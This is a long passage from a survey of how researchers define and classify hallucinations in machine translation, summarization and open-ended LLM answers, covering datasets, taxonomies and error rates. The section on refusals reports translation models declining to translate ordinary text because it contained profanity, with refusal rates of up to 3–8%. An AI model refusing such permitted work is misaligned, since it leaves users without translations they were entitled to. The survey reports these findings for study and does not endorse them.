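Suppose the source is "Sie schenkte ihm einen Strauß", which means "She gave him a bouquet", and the system writes "She gave him a waltz". Bouquets and waltzes have no obvious connection, so an annotator who looks no further will call "waltz" a hallucination. But Strauß is also the surname of the composer Johann Strauss, who was famous for his waltzes. An annotator who thinks of this has a possible explanation for the error and will call it a mistranslation.

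The result therefore depends on the annotator's ingenuity. The output and the system are the same under both verdicts, and the theory about the composer, though reasonable, might be wrong. Longer sentences make the problem worse because they give the annotator more source words on which to base a theory.

*HalOmi* includes a real example in which judging one word at a time could easily have led annotators to a different verdict. The model translated the German fragment "Selbstangabe) nur geprüfte Dokumente", which means something like "self-reported) only verified documents", as "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying." The annotators marked every word as hallucinated, which is surely right because the whole sentence is unrelated to the German. An inventive annotator could still have linked some of the words to the source, since "nur" can mean "just", a self-report is something one says,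 and verifying a document is a way of being sure about it.

The annotators were stricter than the test in another case. The model translated "Speaker of the House" into Spanish using the full name of the chamber, "Cámara de Representantes", and they marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated, even though the Spanish is correct and the connection with "House" is obvious. They seem to have asked whether the extra words had source words of their own, which is a different test. Dale and colleagues raise the general problem when they discuss borderline cases, asking "what does it really mean to have a hallucinated translation?"

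Annotators had to pass a qualification test whose 15 items included nine hallucinations and five mistranslations, and a second translator reviewed each annotator's work. These steps can teach people to apply the rule in similar ways, but they don't make the word "reasonable" any more exact.

### Outputs that mislead nobody

Dale and colleagues discarded translations that were garbled or in the wrong language, for two reasons. First, hallucinations are mostly fluent, so they can mislead a user into trusting them, whereas incomprehensible text is plainly bad. Second, a reader can recognize incomprehensible text without looking at the source, but whether a translation is a hallucination depends on the source, since a sentence like "The staff were very friendly and helpful" would be a good translation of some other sentence.

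The exclusion makes sense for garbled text but is less convincing for output in the wrong language, since someone who asks for Japanese and receives Chinese may be unable to read either.

### Omissions and repetition

Researchers have gradually stopped counting omissions as hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues report that the 2018 study counted shortened outputs and copies of the source sentence, and they exclude both. Guerreiro and colleagues class omissions as translation errors. Dale and colleagues label omissions separately, so a translation can have both problems, and most fully hallucinated translations also omit the entire source. Separating the two is sensible because omitting content is different from inventing it. In speech recognition, however, Ramirez and colleagues include runs of missing words in their hallucination rate.

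The labels can still produce odd results when a translation is very poor. In one *HalOmi* example, an ice hockey player "had 2 goals and 2 assists", and the Chinese translation says he won two awards but did not receive any. The annotators marked only the second half as hallucinated, so they apparently accepted the "two awards" as a bad translation of something. But they also marked the goals and assists as omitted, as if nothing in the Chinese corresponded to them.

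Repetition fits the idea of "no attempt" less well, since the sentence about aporia is at least on the right subject. Raunak and colleagues and Guerreiro and colleagues still count repetition as hallucination. They identify it by its form, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that repetitive outputs may be fully or only partly detached. *HalOmi* has no category for repetition. Its settings also prevented the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens, so long loops could hardly occur.

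### Detached text from large language models

All of these schemes describe systems that only translate. An LLM translates when asked, but it can also respond to the request in other ways. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) reports such responses from an early version of ChatGPT, which sometimes wrote in the wrong language, added material or failed to translate. In one case it replied that the source was in English and so "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese". When the researchers made small changes to the source sentences, ChatGPT produced none of the repetition common in older systems.

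Some later LLMs still produce repetitive output, however. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports many oscillatory outputs among the hallucinated translations it examined.

Detached text also persists, especially in languages with little training data, and the older categories describe it well. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), LLMs translating from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, often produced irrelevant text, or text that was on the right topic but otherwise unrelated to the source. In some cases, every output for conversations about medicine was a hallucination. A few hallucinations were built around one key word of the source, as the hotel sentence was built around Stockholm.

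Such failures are much rarer in widely used languages. For *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used four LLMs to produce 16 million translations from English into eleven languages. Three other LLMs checked these for hallucinations, and linguists reviewed the outputs that at least two of the three had flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 cases, or about one in 3,000 translations, although the automatic step may have missed some. Several leading LLMs of the time had hallucination rates close to zero on test sets built from older systems.

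Wu and colleagues argue that a definition based only on the source no longer suffices. They call any output a hallucination if it departs from the constraints of either the source or the instruction to translate, and they distinguish four types:

- *Untranslated content* repeats or paraphrases the source in its own language.
- *Incorrect target language* is text in a language that is neither the source's nor the one requested.
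- *Extraneous addition* is significant information with no basis in the source.
- *Repetition* is the same as in older systems.

In the first two types, the text is detached from the instruction, and in the last two it is detached from the source. The most common type varied by model. Text in the wrong language made up 69% of the cases from GPT-4o mini and 67% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whereas additions made up 69% of those from Qwen3-Max.

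This wider definition is useful for testing products, but it gives ordinary errors and fabrications the same name. In one of their examples, a model asked to translate a heading about small arms into Japanese wrote it in Chinese, keeping the subject and both dates and making nothing up. The mistake can also be traced to the models' tendency to confuse similar languages, writing Chinese for Japanese and Spanish for Portuguese.

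The additions are much closer to fabrication. The Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" added that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. The rest is accurate. The 2022 taxonomy has no obvious category for a case like this because it labels whole sentences, but a word-by-word scheme such as *HalOmi*'s can mark the invented detail.

### Refusals, comments and answers

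Some LLM outputs contain no translation but are hardly fabrications. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, collected examples at a commercial translation company. They use the broader term "overgeneration" and reserve "confabulation" for fabricated text, but they class refusals as detached, along with long invented passages. In one refusal, the source was a complaint, with swearing, about a file that wouldn't open in OneDrive. The model apologized, mentioned the profanity and offered to translate a politer version.

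Refusals can be fairly common. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a small Llama model refused up to 3% of requests to translate posts by internet users. With guidelines added to the prompt, it refused up to 8%, probably because the guidelines included an instruction to preserve profanity.

A refusal is the clearest example of not trying to translate. But unlike the hotel sentence, it responds to what the source contains, so it is not detached from the source in the same way. Nor would anyone mistake it for something the original author wrote.

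The same applies to phrases like "Certainly! Here is the translation", which Vasileva and Sim call partially detached, and to comments on word choice, which they call detached. Other researchers classify such material separately from hallucination. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) treats introductory phrases and repeated source sentences as failures to follow instructions. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) labels untranslated, half-translated and endlessly repetitive texts "invalid output".

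LLMs may also answer a question instead of translating it. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but developers evidently worry about it. The translation prompt in *MDER-DR* (2026), a project on question answering, tells the model not to answer the question, then repeats the instruction in capital letters. If a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish writes "París", it has not attempted a translation. Yet the word would not count as a hallucination under *HalOmi*'s test, because Paris has an obvious connection with both "capital" and "France".

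With older systems, "no attempt to translate" and "made up" described mostly the same outputs, because those systems could produce little except sentences that looked like translations. This is no longer true with LLMs, which also produce other kinds of text. A better criterion for fabrication is whether the output presents invented content as if it were in the source. The hotel sentence and the purchase on Tmall meet this criterion, but refusals, introductory phrases, comments and accurate translations into the wrong language do not.

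### Additions of a word or two

Small, plausible additions are hard to classify even by this criterion. Vasileva and Sim created a new category, "minimally detached", for fluent and mostly correct translations with only a couple of extra words. Their example is an English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch translation adds that the country is North Korea, which Vasileva and Sim warn could be politically insensitive. But the model may well have guessed correctly, and a human translator with the whole article might have added the name for clarity. They note that some additions are legitimate, such as writing out an acronym in full. Whether such an addition is a fabrication or a help to the reader can depend on whether it is true and whether the translator had grounds for it, and comparing the translation with a single source sentence can't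 settle either question.

Invented words are hard to classify for a different reason. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) examines words that LLMs made up when translating into Irish, and calls them hallucinations. A made-up word is a fabrication in that it doesn't exist in the language. But if it stands in for a particular English word, it is also an attempt to translate that word, which makes it an ordinary error on Guerreiro and colleagues' view.

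Some recent work defines hallucination without using the idea of an attempt. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) counts a translation as a hallucination if the source does not logically support it. Its categories include changed names (such as "Hanover" for "Hamburg"), numbers, dates and negations. For *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark hallucinated passages in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs, far more than in any of the earlier datasets described here. They describe hallucinations as outputs that "may be fluent yet unfaithful to the source content". Read literally, that also covers a wrong name, which Guerreiro and colleagues had set aside.

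## Summarization: content the document does not support

The most influential definition of hallucination in summarization comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which calls a summary hallucinated if it contains any span, or run of words, that the document does not support. The definition allows paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document. A summary with "Hanover" where the document has "Hamburg" is therefore hallucinated, as is one with the wrong number of casualties. Guerreiro and colleagues class such mistakes as translation errors, but the summarization definition gives ordinary errors and inventions the same label.

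The task may explain the difference. A translator has to render every part of the source, so an annotator can ask which part a wrong word stands for. A summary leaves out most of the document and condenses the rest, so often no particular phrase corresponds to the wrong word. The annotator can more easily ask whether the document supports the claim.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic content

Maynez and colleagues divide unsupported content into *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the document, and *extrinsic* hallucinations, which add information that is not in it. Suppose a system has to summarize this invented announcement: "Reykjavik will open two swimming pools next year and close one, the city council said on Monday." Suppose also that the council is paying for the pools itself, which the announcement doesn't mention.

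| Summary | Type |
|---|---|
| Reykjavik plans to open two pools and close another. | Faithful |
| Reykjavik will open one pool next year and close two. | Intrinsic error |
| A Norwegian billionaire is paying for two new pools in Reykjavik. | False addition (extrinsic) |
| Reykjavik, the capital of Iceland, will open two pools next year. | True addition (extrinsic) |

The swapped numbers look like a slip, and the billionaire looks made up. But the announcement doesn't mention "the capital of Iceland" either, so an annotator who checks only the announcement can't tell which addition is true. If a Norwegian billionaire really were paying, that claim would also be true, even if the system had produced it in the same way.

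In their survey, Ji and colleagues classify unsupported content by whether the document contradicts it or leaves it open, while Maynez and colleagues classify it by whether its material comes from the document. The two definitions can give different results. In one of Maynez and colleagues' examples, an article about the London mayoral election names Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate, and a system called him a "former London mayor". They class this as intrinsic because the name and the office both come from the article. Yet they also note that the article does not confirm the claim, which would make it extrinsic under the survey's definition. The origin of the material is the better guide for separating slips from inventions, since it indicates whether the system was using what the document contains.

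### Unsupported content in news summaries

Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles from XSum, a collection that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary. Four systems, all small by present standards, summarized every article, and the original human-written sentence served as a fifth summary. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries, marked the unsupported spans and labeled each one intrinsic or extrinsic. In the table below, a summary counts only if all three annotators gave at least one word the same label.

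| Source of summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, built on a pretrained language model | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Human journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

By this measure, the journalists hallucinated more often than two of the four systems. This is because each "summary" in the collection is the sentence that introduced the article, which often contains true details missing from the rest of the article. The systems were trained on about 204,000 such pairs. The training data therefore explains why they add details, though not always where a particular detail came from.

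The journalists made far fewer intrinsic errors. Maynez and colleagues suggest that these errors come from a poor grasp of the document, and that extrinsic content comes from choosing words with too little regard for it. The copying system fits this idea, since it had the lowest extrinsic rate and the highest intrinsic rate. However, its extrinsic rate was less than one percentage point below BertS2S's, which is weak evidence for two separate causes.

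The annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true, and few were. Even for BertS2S, which did best, only about a tenth of the hallucinated summaries were true, or 7.8% of all its summaries.

### Additions that are true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, got a very different result on the same collection. They checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, a newer system. Of these, 55 misrepresented the source articles and another 862 were additions that the articles did not support. Just over half of the additions (441) were true, so it matters how researchers classify true additions. For example, one article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude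 Juncker".

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail made the whole summary count as false, and they counted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed. Cao and colleagues judged each detail separately and used a better system.

They also found a way to predict which additions are true. For a detail e, let c be the rest of the summary and S the article. They compared two probabilities:

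- the prior, P(e | c), which a language model assigns without seeing the article
- the posterior, P(e | c, S), which a model assigns after reading it

An article should make little difference to the probability a model assigns to a false detail. It could make a true one much more likely, since an article about a Mr Juncker addressing the European Parliament strongly suggests "Jean-Claude" without containing the name. A simple classifier that used the probabilities with and without the article, along with whether the detail appears in it, judged correctly whether details were true 91% of the time, compared with 81% for checking only whether the detail appears. This suggests that true additions are more closely tied to the source than false ones, although the source states neither.

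Researchers disagree about whether a summary may contain such additions. Maynez and colleagues would allow them if they improve the summary and the summary is true given the document and background knowledge. People who summarize draw on what they know, and a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues likewise argue that background can help a reader understand the summary.

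Other researchers hold systems strictly to the document. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, judge a summary's facts only against the article. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, count even a true statement as a hallucination if the passage does not support it. The strict rule is appealing when people read a summary in place of the document. A lawyer's summary of a witness statement misrepresents the evidence if it includes a fact the witness never mentioned, even a true one.

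But a strict standard can also make careful writers look unreliable. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) counted the sentences with hallucinations in summaries written by GPT-4 and by humans. In summaries of several news articles at once, they found 5 such sentences from GPT-4 and 62 from humans, and 73% of the human hallucinations were extrinsic. They concluded that most conventional summarization research was no longer necessary.

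Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reply that this kind of test counts legitimate background as hallucination. They compared human summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the fact-checking software could use only the source document, the human summaries scored below the models' average on one of five collections, SciNews (0.69 against 0.74). SciNews pairs research papers with summaries for the general public, and the summary writers often explain things the papers take for granted. When the software could also use the web, the human summaries' score recovered.

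Background information cannot explain the whole disagreement between the two studies, since in the 2026 comparison the human summaries did better on the other four collections even under the strict test. The quality of the human summaries probably matters too. Whether a true addition is an error depends on what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues, for example, told the models they could explain technical terms for SciNews but forbade outside information for the other collections. Even when a true addition breaks the instructions, "made up" describes it poorly.

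The strict rule is also hard to automate. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four LLMs to list everything in a summary that its document did not support. They sorted 150 of each model's misses into categories, and the most common category for every model was true information that the document did not contain. In one example, the document mentions an asteroid and the summary correctly identifies it as Ryugu. When annotators replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, the checker caught 88.1% of them. It apparently missed the true versions because they matched what it had learned in training.

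### Seven categories of error

Pagnoni and colleagues replaced the two-way split with seven categories, which they illustrate with a short text about vaccines. In the text, the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after a 2014 outbreak. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could complete clinical trials. The text also says that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although trials have started.

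| Category | What is wrong | Example, slightly shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "They say" a vaccine is unlikely, with no earlier mention of scientists. |
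| Discourse link | The order or connection of events | Scientists must complete trials, then sequence the DNA. |
| Out of article | Content absent from the article | China has started trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | Too garbled to have a clear meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Most of these look like slips. The entity, circumstance and discourse-link examples rearrange material from the text, and the coreference example leaves out who "they" are. "Rejected" is not in the text, but it clearly replaces "approved", so a translation researcher would probably see a failed attempt to convey that word. Garbled grammar is neither a factual slip nor an invention. The out-of-article category is the only remaining candidate for invention, and only "China" is new in that example.

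*InFi-Check* (2026), a fact-checking project, still uses several of these categories and groups predicate, entity, circumstance, coreference and discourse-link errors together as intrinsic. This group comes close to a list of slips, but its categories depend on an error's role in the sentence, which doesn't reveal where the wrong word came from. The year 2014 is a mix-up of two dates. If the summary had instead dated the approval to 2011, which appears nowhere in the text, that would also fit the definition of a circumstance error, even though the year might be pure invention.

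Pagnoni and colleagues had three annotators apply the categories to each sentence of 2,250 summaries by older systems. Half of the articles came from XSum, where 92% of the summaries had at least one error, most often an out-of-article or entity error. The rest were CNN and Daily Mail stories, whose summaries stay closer to the wording of the articles. There, 43% of the summaries had at least one error, most often an entity or coreference error. The copying design that Maynez and colleagues had also tested made errors in 26% of its CNN and Daily Mail summaries and in more than 96% of its XSum summaries. The mix of slips and inventions therefore seems to depend heavily on the examples a system learns from, as well as on how it works.

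### Borderline content

Bao and colleagues thought that a simple choice between "faithful" and "hallucinated" hid two sorts of borderline case: additions that readers welcome, and passages on which competent readers disagree. Their benchmark, FaithBench, has four labels:

- *Consistent* content agrees with the passage.
- *Benign* content is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or even welcome it.
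- *Questionable* content may or may not be a hallucination, depending on whom one asks.
- *Unwanted* content is clearly a hallucination and not benign.

They divide unwanted content into intrinsic and extrinsic, but count an addition as extrinsic only if it is untrue. If "Jean-Claude" were correct, Maynez and colleagues would still classify it as extrinsic, but it would be benign under this narrower definition.

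The benchmark contains 660 summaries, one by each of ten LLMs for each of 66 passages. Bao and colleagues chose passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about many of the summaries, reasoning that software can already find the obvious hallucinations. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, marked suspect spans, with two or three annotators per summary. Each summary received the worst label given to any of its spans. From best to worst, the labels were consistent, benign, questionable, and unwanted. The annotators agreed less when they had to use the two middle labels, and Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that the borderline cases are real.

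The extra labels change how models compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both had some kind of hallucination in 83.6% of their summaries, so a binary label would have made them look equally unreliable. But 49% of Claude's summaries had unwanted content, compared with 70% of Qwen's. These rates apply only to the difficult cases the researchers selected.

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that the labels "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective. They point to a summary that mentions the "2014 Man Booker Prize shortlist" when the passage gives only the number of years the prize has existed. The FaithBench annotators all accepted the summary as consistent, although working out the year takes outside knowledge.

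Ding and colleagues therefore created a category called "Out-Dependent". If D is the document, E is outside knowledge and s is a sentence of the summary, then:

- s is *Contradicting* if D implies that s is false.
- s is *Out-Dependent* if D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do.
- s is *Fabricated* if D implies neither s nor its opposite, and D and E together do not imply s.

In one example, the document reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament. Golf fans would not see this as an addition, because the tournament's winner receives a green jacket. Annotators had to cite a web page for any outside knowledge they used, and a citation is easier to check than whether a reader would welcome the addition.

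In this scheme, the label "Fabricated" can cover a misattributed fact as well as an invented claim. One summary credits the fighter Conor McGregor with an eighth title defense that was his opponent's. Another claims that the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record with two holes-in-one, when the record was for the total of five that all players scored that day. Both summaries attach a fact from the document to the wrong person, so both look like slips. But Ding and colleagues label the first Contradicting and the second Fabricated, because the document contradicts only the claim about McGregor.

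### How the mix has changed

The studies discussed so far used different documents and labels, so their figures cannot be compared directly across years. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) made a cleaner comparison by having GPT-4 and a smaller LLM, Alpaca, summarize the same dialogues that earlier researchers had used to test older systems. Logical errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, made up over half of the older systems' errors but only 17% of the LLMs' errors.

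About 38% of the LLMs' errors, compared with 1% of BART's, were what Ferracane and colleagues call *circumstantial inference*, a plausible conclusion without direct evidence. In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary refers to Johnny as "their son". The dialogue never mentions how they are related, but people who know each other rarely spell out such things, so the guess is reasonable. The same kind of inference is more dangerous in a medical setting, where a system might conclude from talk of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes.

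These inferences fit neither side of the distinction well. The model did not misread anything, and its guess had some basis in the dialogue. Outside knowledge cannot always settle whether the guess is right, because linguists wrote one of the two sets of dialogues as exercises, and there are no facts about those speakers beyond the text.

Newer models also produce a lot of content that depends on outside knowledge. Across all the models that Ding and colleagues examined, 12% of sentences were Fabricated and 9% were Out-Dependent. GPT-5 produced fewer clear errors than doubtful sentences, with 6% of its sentences unfaithful and 16% either Out-Dependent or open to more than one reading.

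The errors that remain in strong models are often slips. Liu and colleagues report subtle distortions in LLM summaries, including changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. LLMs are not especially good at finding such errors. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of dialogue summaries, GPT-5 and other LLM judges detected added context fairly well but struggled with changes of meaning. Peisakhovsky and colleagues, by contrast, found that checkers miss true additions. The judges in *DIAL-SUMMER* probably did better because additions to a private conversation are rarely facts that a model already knows.

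Models still invent content, however. In the sample used by Ding and colleagues, 32% of sentences by the small model Qwen3-8B were unfaithful. *AraHalluEval* (2025) tested twelve LLMs in Arabic and found that fabrication and inconsistency with the document were the most frequent problems in summaries.

Research on summarization pays little attention to summaries wholly unrelated to their source, the equivalent of the hotel sentence in translation. Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 64 almost entirely fabricated summaries from their data because marking individual errors in them would have been meaningless. Recent classifications do include smaller inventions as a separate category. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types of hallucination in summaries of financial texts and separates "detail fabrication" from swapped names and wrong numbers. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for summaries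 of novels, separates "event fabrication" from errors about characters, numbers and times. Both count every type on their lists as a hallucination, whether the model gets something wrong or makes it up.

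## Large language models: answers given without knowledge

The tests used for transcripts, translations and summaries all compare an output with a source, so they can't be used when someone asks an LLM a question without supplying a document. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small model, Mistral 7B, placed the Java Trench in the Pacific Ocean instead of the Indian Ocean. Nothing in the question corresponds to either ocean, so a rule against content with no counterpart would reject every informative answer. A reader can learn from an encyclopedia that "Pacific" is wrong, but not whether the model misremembered the ocean or invented an answer.

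*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a set of 10,923 test prompts, includes both summarization tasks and questions without a source document. For the summaries, the researchers used the familiar split between intrinsic and extrinsic content, and judged 83 of 100 errors by the better models to be intrinsic. They needed another way to classify errors in answers to the questions. Researchers classifying errors without a source document have looked at whether the thing described exists, where the claim came from, what knowledge the model has, and how confident its answer is.

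### Invented papers and wrong years

Citations are the clearest example, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Giving the wrong year for a real paper is an ordinary error, but citing a paper that nobody wrote is fabrication.

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, counted fabricated citations separately from erroneous citations of real works. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, and then looked up all 636 works cited. They accepted a work as real if they found one with the same or nearly the same title and authors, even if other details were wrong. If a work seemed not to exist, they also browsed the journal issue in which it should have appeared.

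| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 222 | 414 |
| Invented works | 55% | 18% |
| Real works cited with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |
| Real works cited with the wrong year | 22% | 16% |

(The last two rows are shares of the real works only.)

Some of the wrong years have an obvious origin. For older works, the models often gave the date when the text went online instead of the original publication date. The invented works also contain real details. Only 2% of the invented articles were attributed to an invented journal. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which checked the reference lists of 50 recent surveys of LLM research, likewise found that fabricated references recombine real bibliographic elements. Every author and journal in such a reference may be real, but there is no particular paper that the reference misdescribes.

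Checking whether a cited paper exists works well until the reference is badly garbled. Suppose a model combines one real paper's title with another paper's authors. Walters and Wilder require both title and authors to match, so they would probably count the work as invented. Ravichander and colleagues look up only the title, in the Semantic Scholar index of research papers, so the same reference would pass as real. Neither test checks whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for, which Ravichander and colleagues leave to later work.

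More recent models invent fewer references in the available tests but still get many details wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons, found that 195 of 2,736 references (7%) were fabricated. More than half of all the references had at least one of seven details wrong or missing, so most of the flawed references must cite real works. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found a similar weakness in GPT-4o's reviews of psychiatric research. Among 141 real journal articles, 36% had the wrong DOI, the code that identifies a paper online, and 15% had an error in the list of authors. The studies used different prompts and checked different details, so their rates do not form a trend, but they suggest that a low rate of invention is weak evidence of a model's accuracy.

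Invented references have also reached published research, presumably because authors used LLMs and didn't check the results. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that nearly 300 papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 cited at least one nonexistent work. Half of those papers were from EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references in the proceedings of an annual computing education symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

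Totals across science are much less certain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two studies that each covered about 2.5 million papers. One, published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers between January 2023 and February 2026. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The other study estimated about 147,000 fabricated references for 2025 alone. The studies covered different collections of papers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Such counts can also contain large errors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of references were fabricated. The researchers corrected this to 0.14% after checking the surveys' source files, and attributed the earlier figure to how they had extracted and classified the references.

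Existence is the easiest of these criteria to check, but it applies only when a model names something that might not exist. Many wrong answers instead say something false about a real person or event. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers from the model Fanar, counts both kinds of error as hallucination but labels them separately. "Factual contradiction", which covers incorrect values, accounts for 58.9% of the marked passages, and "factual fabrication", which covers invented content, for 11.1%. If a model has no information about when a real battle took place and gives a year anyway, a wrong year would look like an incorrect value, even though the model made it up just as it would a nonexistent paper.

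### Tracing claims to the training data

One way to tell a misremembered year from an invented one is to look at what the model learned from. Ravichander and colleagues sort wrong claims into three types:

- *Type A*: the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- *Type B*: the training data contained the false claim, or a true one that becomes false out of context.
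- *Type C*: the training data contained neither, and the model overgeneralized. They call this fabrication.

An error can belong to both Type A and Type B. For example, training data might contain news articles that correctly give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy websites that give it as Kenya.

Ravichander and colleagues tried the scheme on software packages, which are ready-made components that a program can import. They asked eight models for Python programs, collected the names of packages missing from the official index, and searched for those names in large collections of training text. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the names appeared there. Some belonged to modules that existed only within one project. Others were discontinued packages, or parts of a package that the model had mistaken for a whole one. Nobody can install these packages, so the names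 would all count as fabrications if existence were the only test. But many have a traceable origin, and the researchers call those Type B errors.

By contrast, when models named the wrong college for a US senator, the collection searched for the Llama models often contained a Wikipedia article with the right one. These are Type A errors, and "misremembered" seems a fair description.

The scheme is least convincing for imaginary events. Ravichander and colleagues asked models about the "famous meeting" between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The small model OLMo went along with the request 66% of the time, and GPT-4 almost never did. Documents in the training data seldom mentioned both people, so the models probably had no account of a meeting to draw on. The researchers still label such an answer Type A if the training data gives both people's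 dates of birth and death alongside their names, because those dates would have ruled the meeting out. Most readers would say that the model made the meeting up, whether or not its training data included the dates.

Tracing also has practical limits. Of the models in the package study, only OLMo came with published training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections of web text as stand-ins for the other models' data. They looked for facts as the models had worded them, which could miss facts that the data only implies. Even if a fact is in the training data, the model may not have learned it. Finding out what a model knows therefore requires testing the model itself.

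### Ignorance and error

Simhi and colleagues divide wrong answers into those the model gives because it lacks the right answer (HK−) and those it gives despite having it (HK+). They call both hallucinations, but their title's distinction between ignorance and error is close to the one between fabrication and ordinary error.

To find out what a model knows, the researchers ask it each question six times. In one run the model picks the most probable token at every step, and in the other five it picks with some randomness. They label the question HK− if none of the six answers is right, and count the answer as known if all six are. They leave out questions with mixed results because they regard knowledge as a spectrum and the causes of errors in the middle as harder to identify.

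They then ask the known questions again in a different setting and check whether the model still answers correctly. The mildest setting adds an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, along with an example. The harshest puts three questions with wrong answers before the real one, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H. Three small models got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the setting and question set. Even when instructed to be factual, they got 4% to 12% wrong.

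The Java Trench answer comes from that mild setting. Mistral had given "Indian Ocean" under the original prompt, so "Pacific Ocean" counts as an error despite knowledge. If the model had never produced the right answer, the same wrong answer would count as an error from ignorance, so on this view the text of an answer is not enough to classify it.

The two labels also predict which errors are easier to fix. When Simhi and colleagues added a line to the prompt asking for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text", it corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge (HK+), depending on the model and setting, but only about 1% to 3% of those made from ignorance (HK−). This follows partly from the labeling, since the model had already failed every HK− question six times and answered every HK+ question correctly six times. Still, it shows that the labels distinguish the two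 kinds of error under a prompt that was not used to assign them.

A weakness of the scheme is that it doesn't distinguish between having learned a wrong answer and having learned no answer. A model trained on texts that repeat a popular misconception may have learned the misconception thoroughly. It would fail all six attempts and be classified as HK−, although its answer clearly comes from what it learned.

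### Answers that change at random

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each token. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, an LLM given identical instructions sometimes names the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They deliberately exclude consistent errors learned from bad data, false statements that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. All of these can look alike to a reader, but they argue that the causes differ.

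The difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. A simple measure of variation would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues mostly use ten answers.
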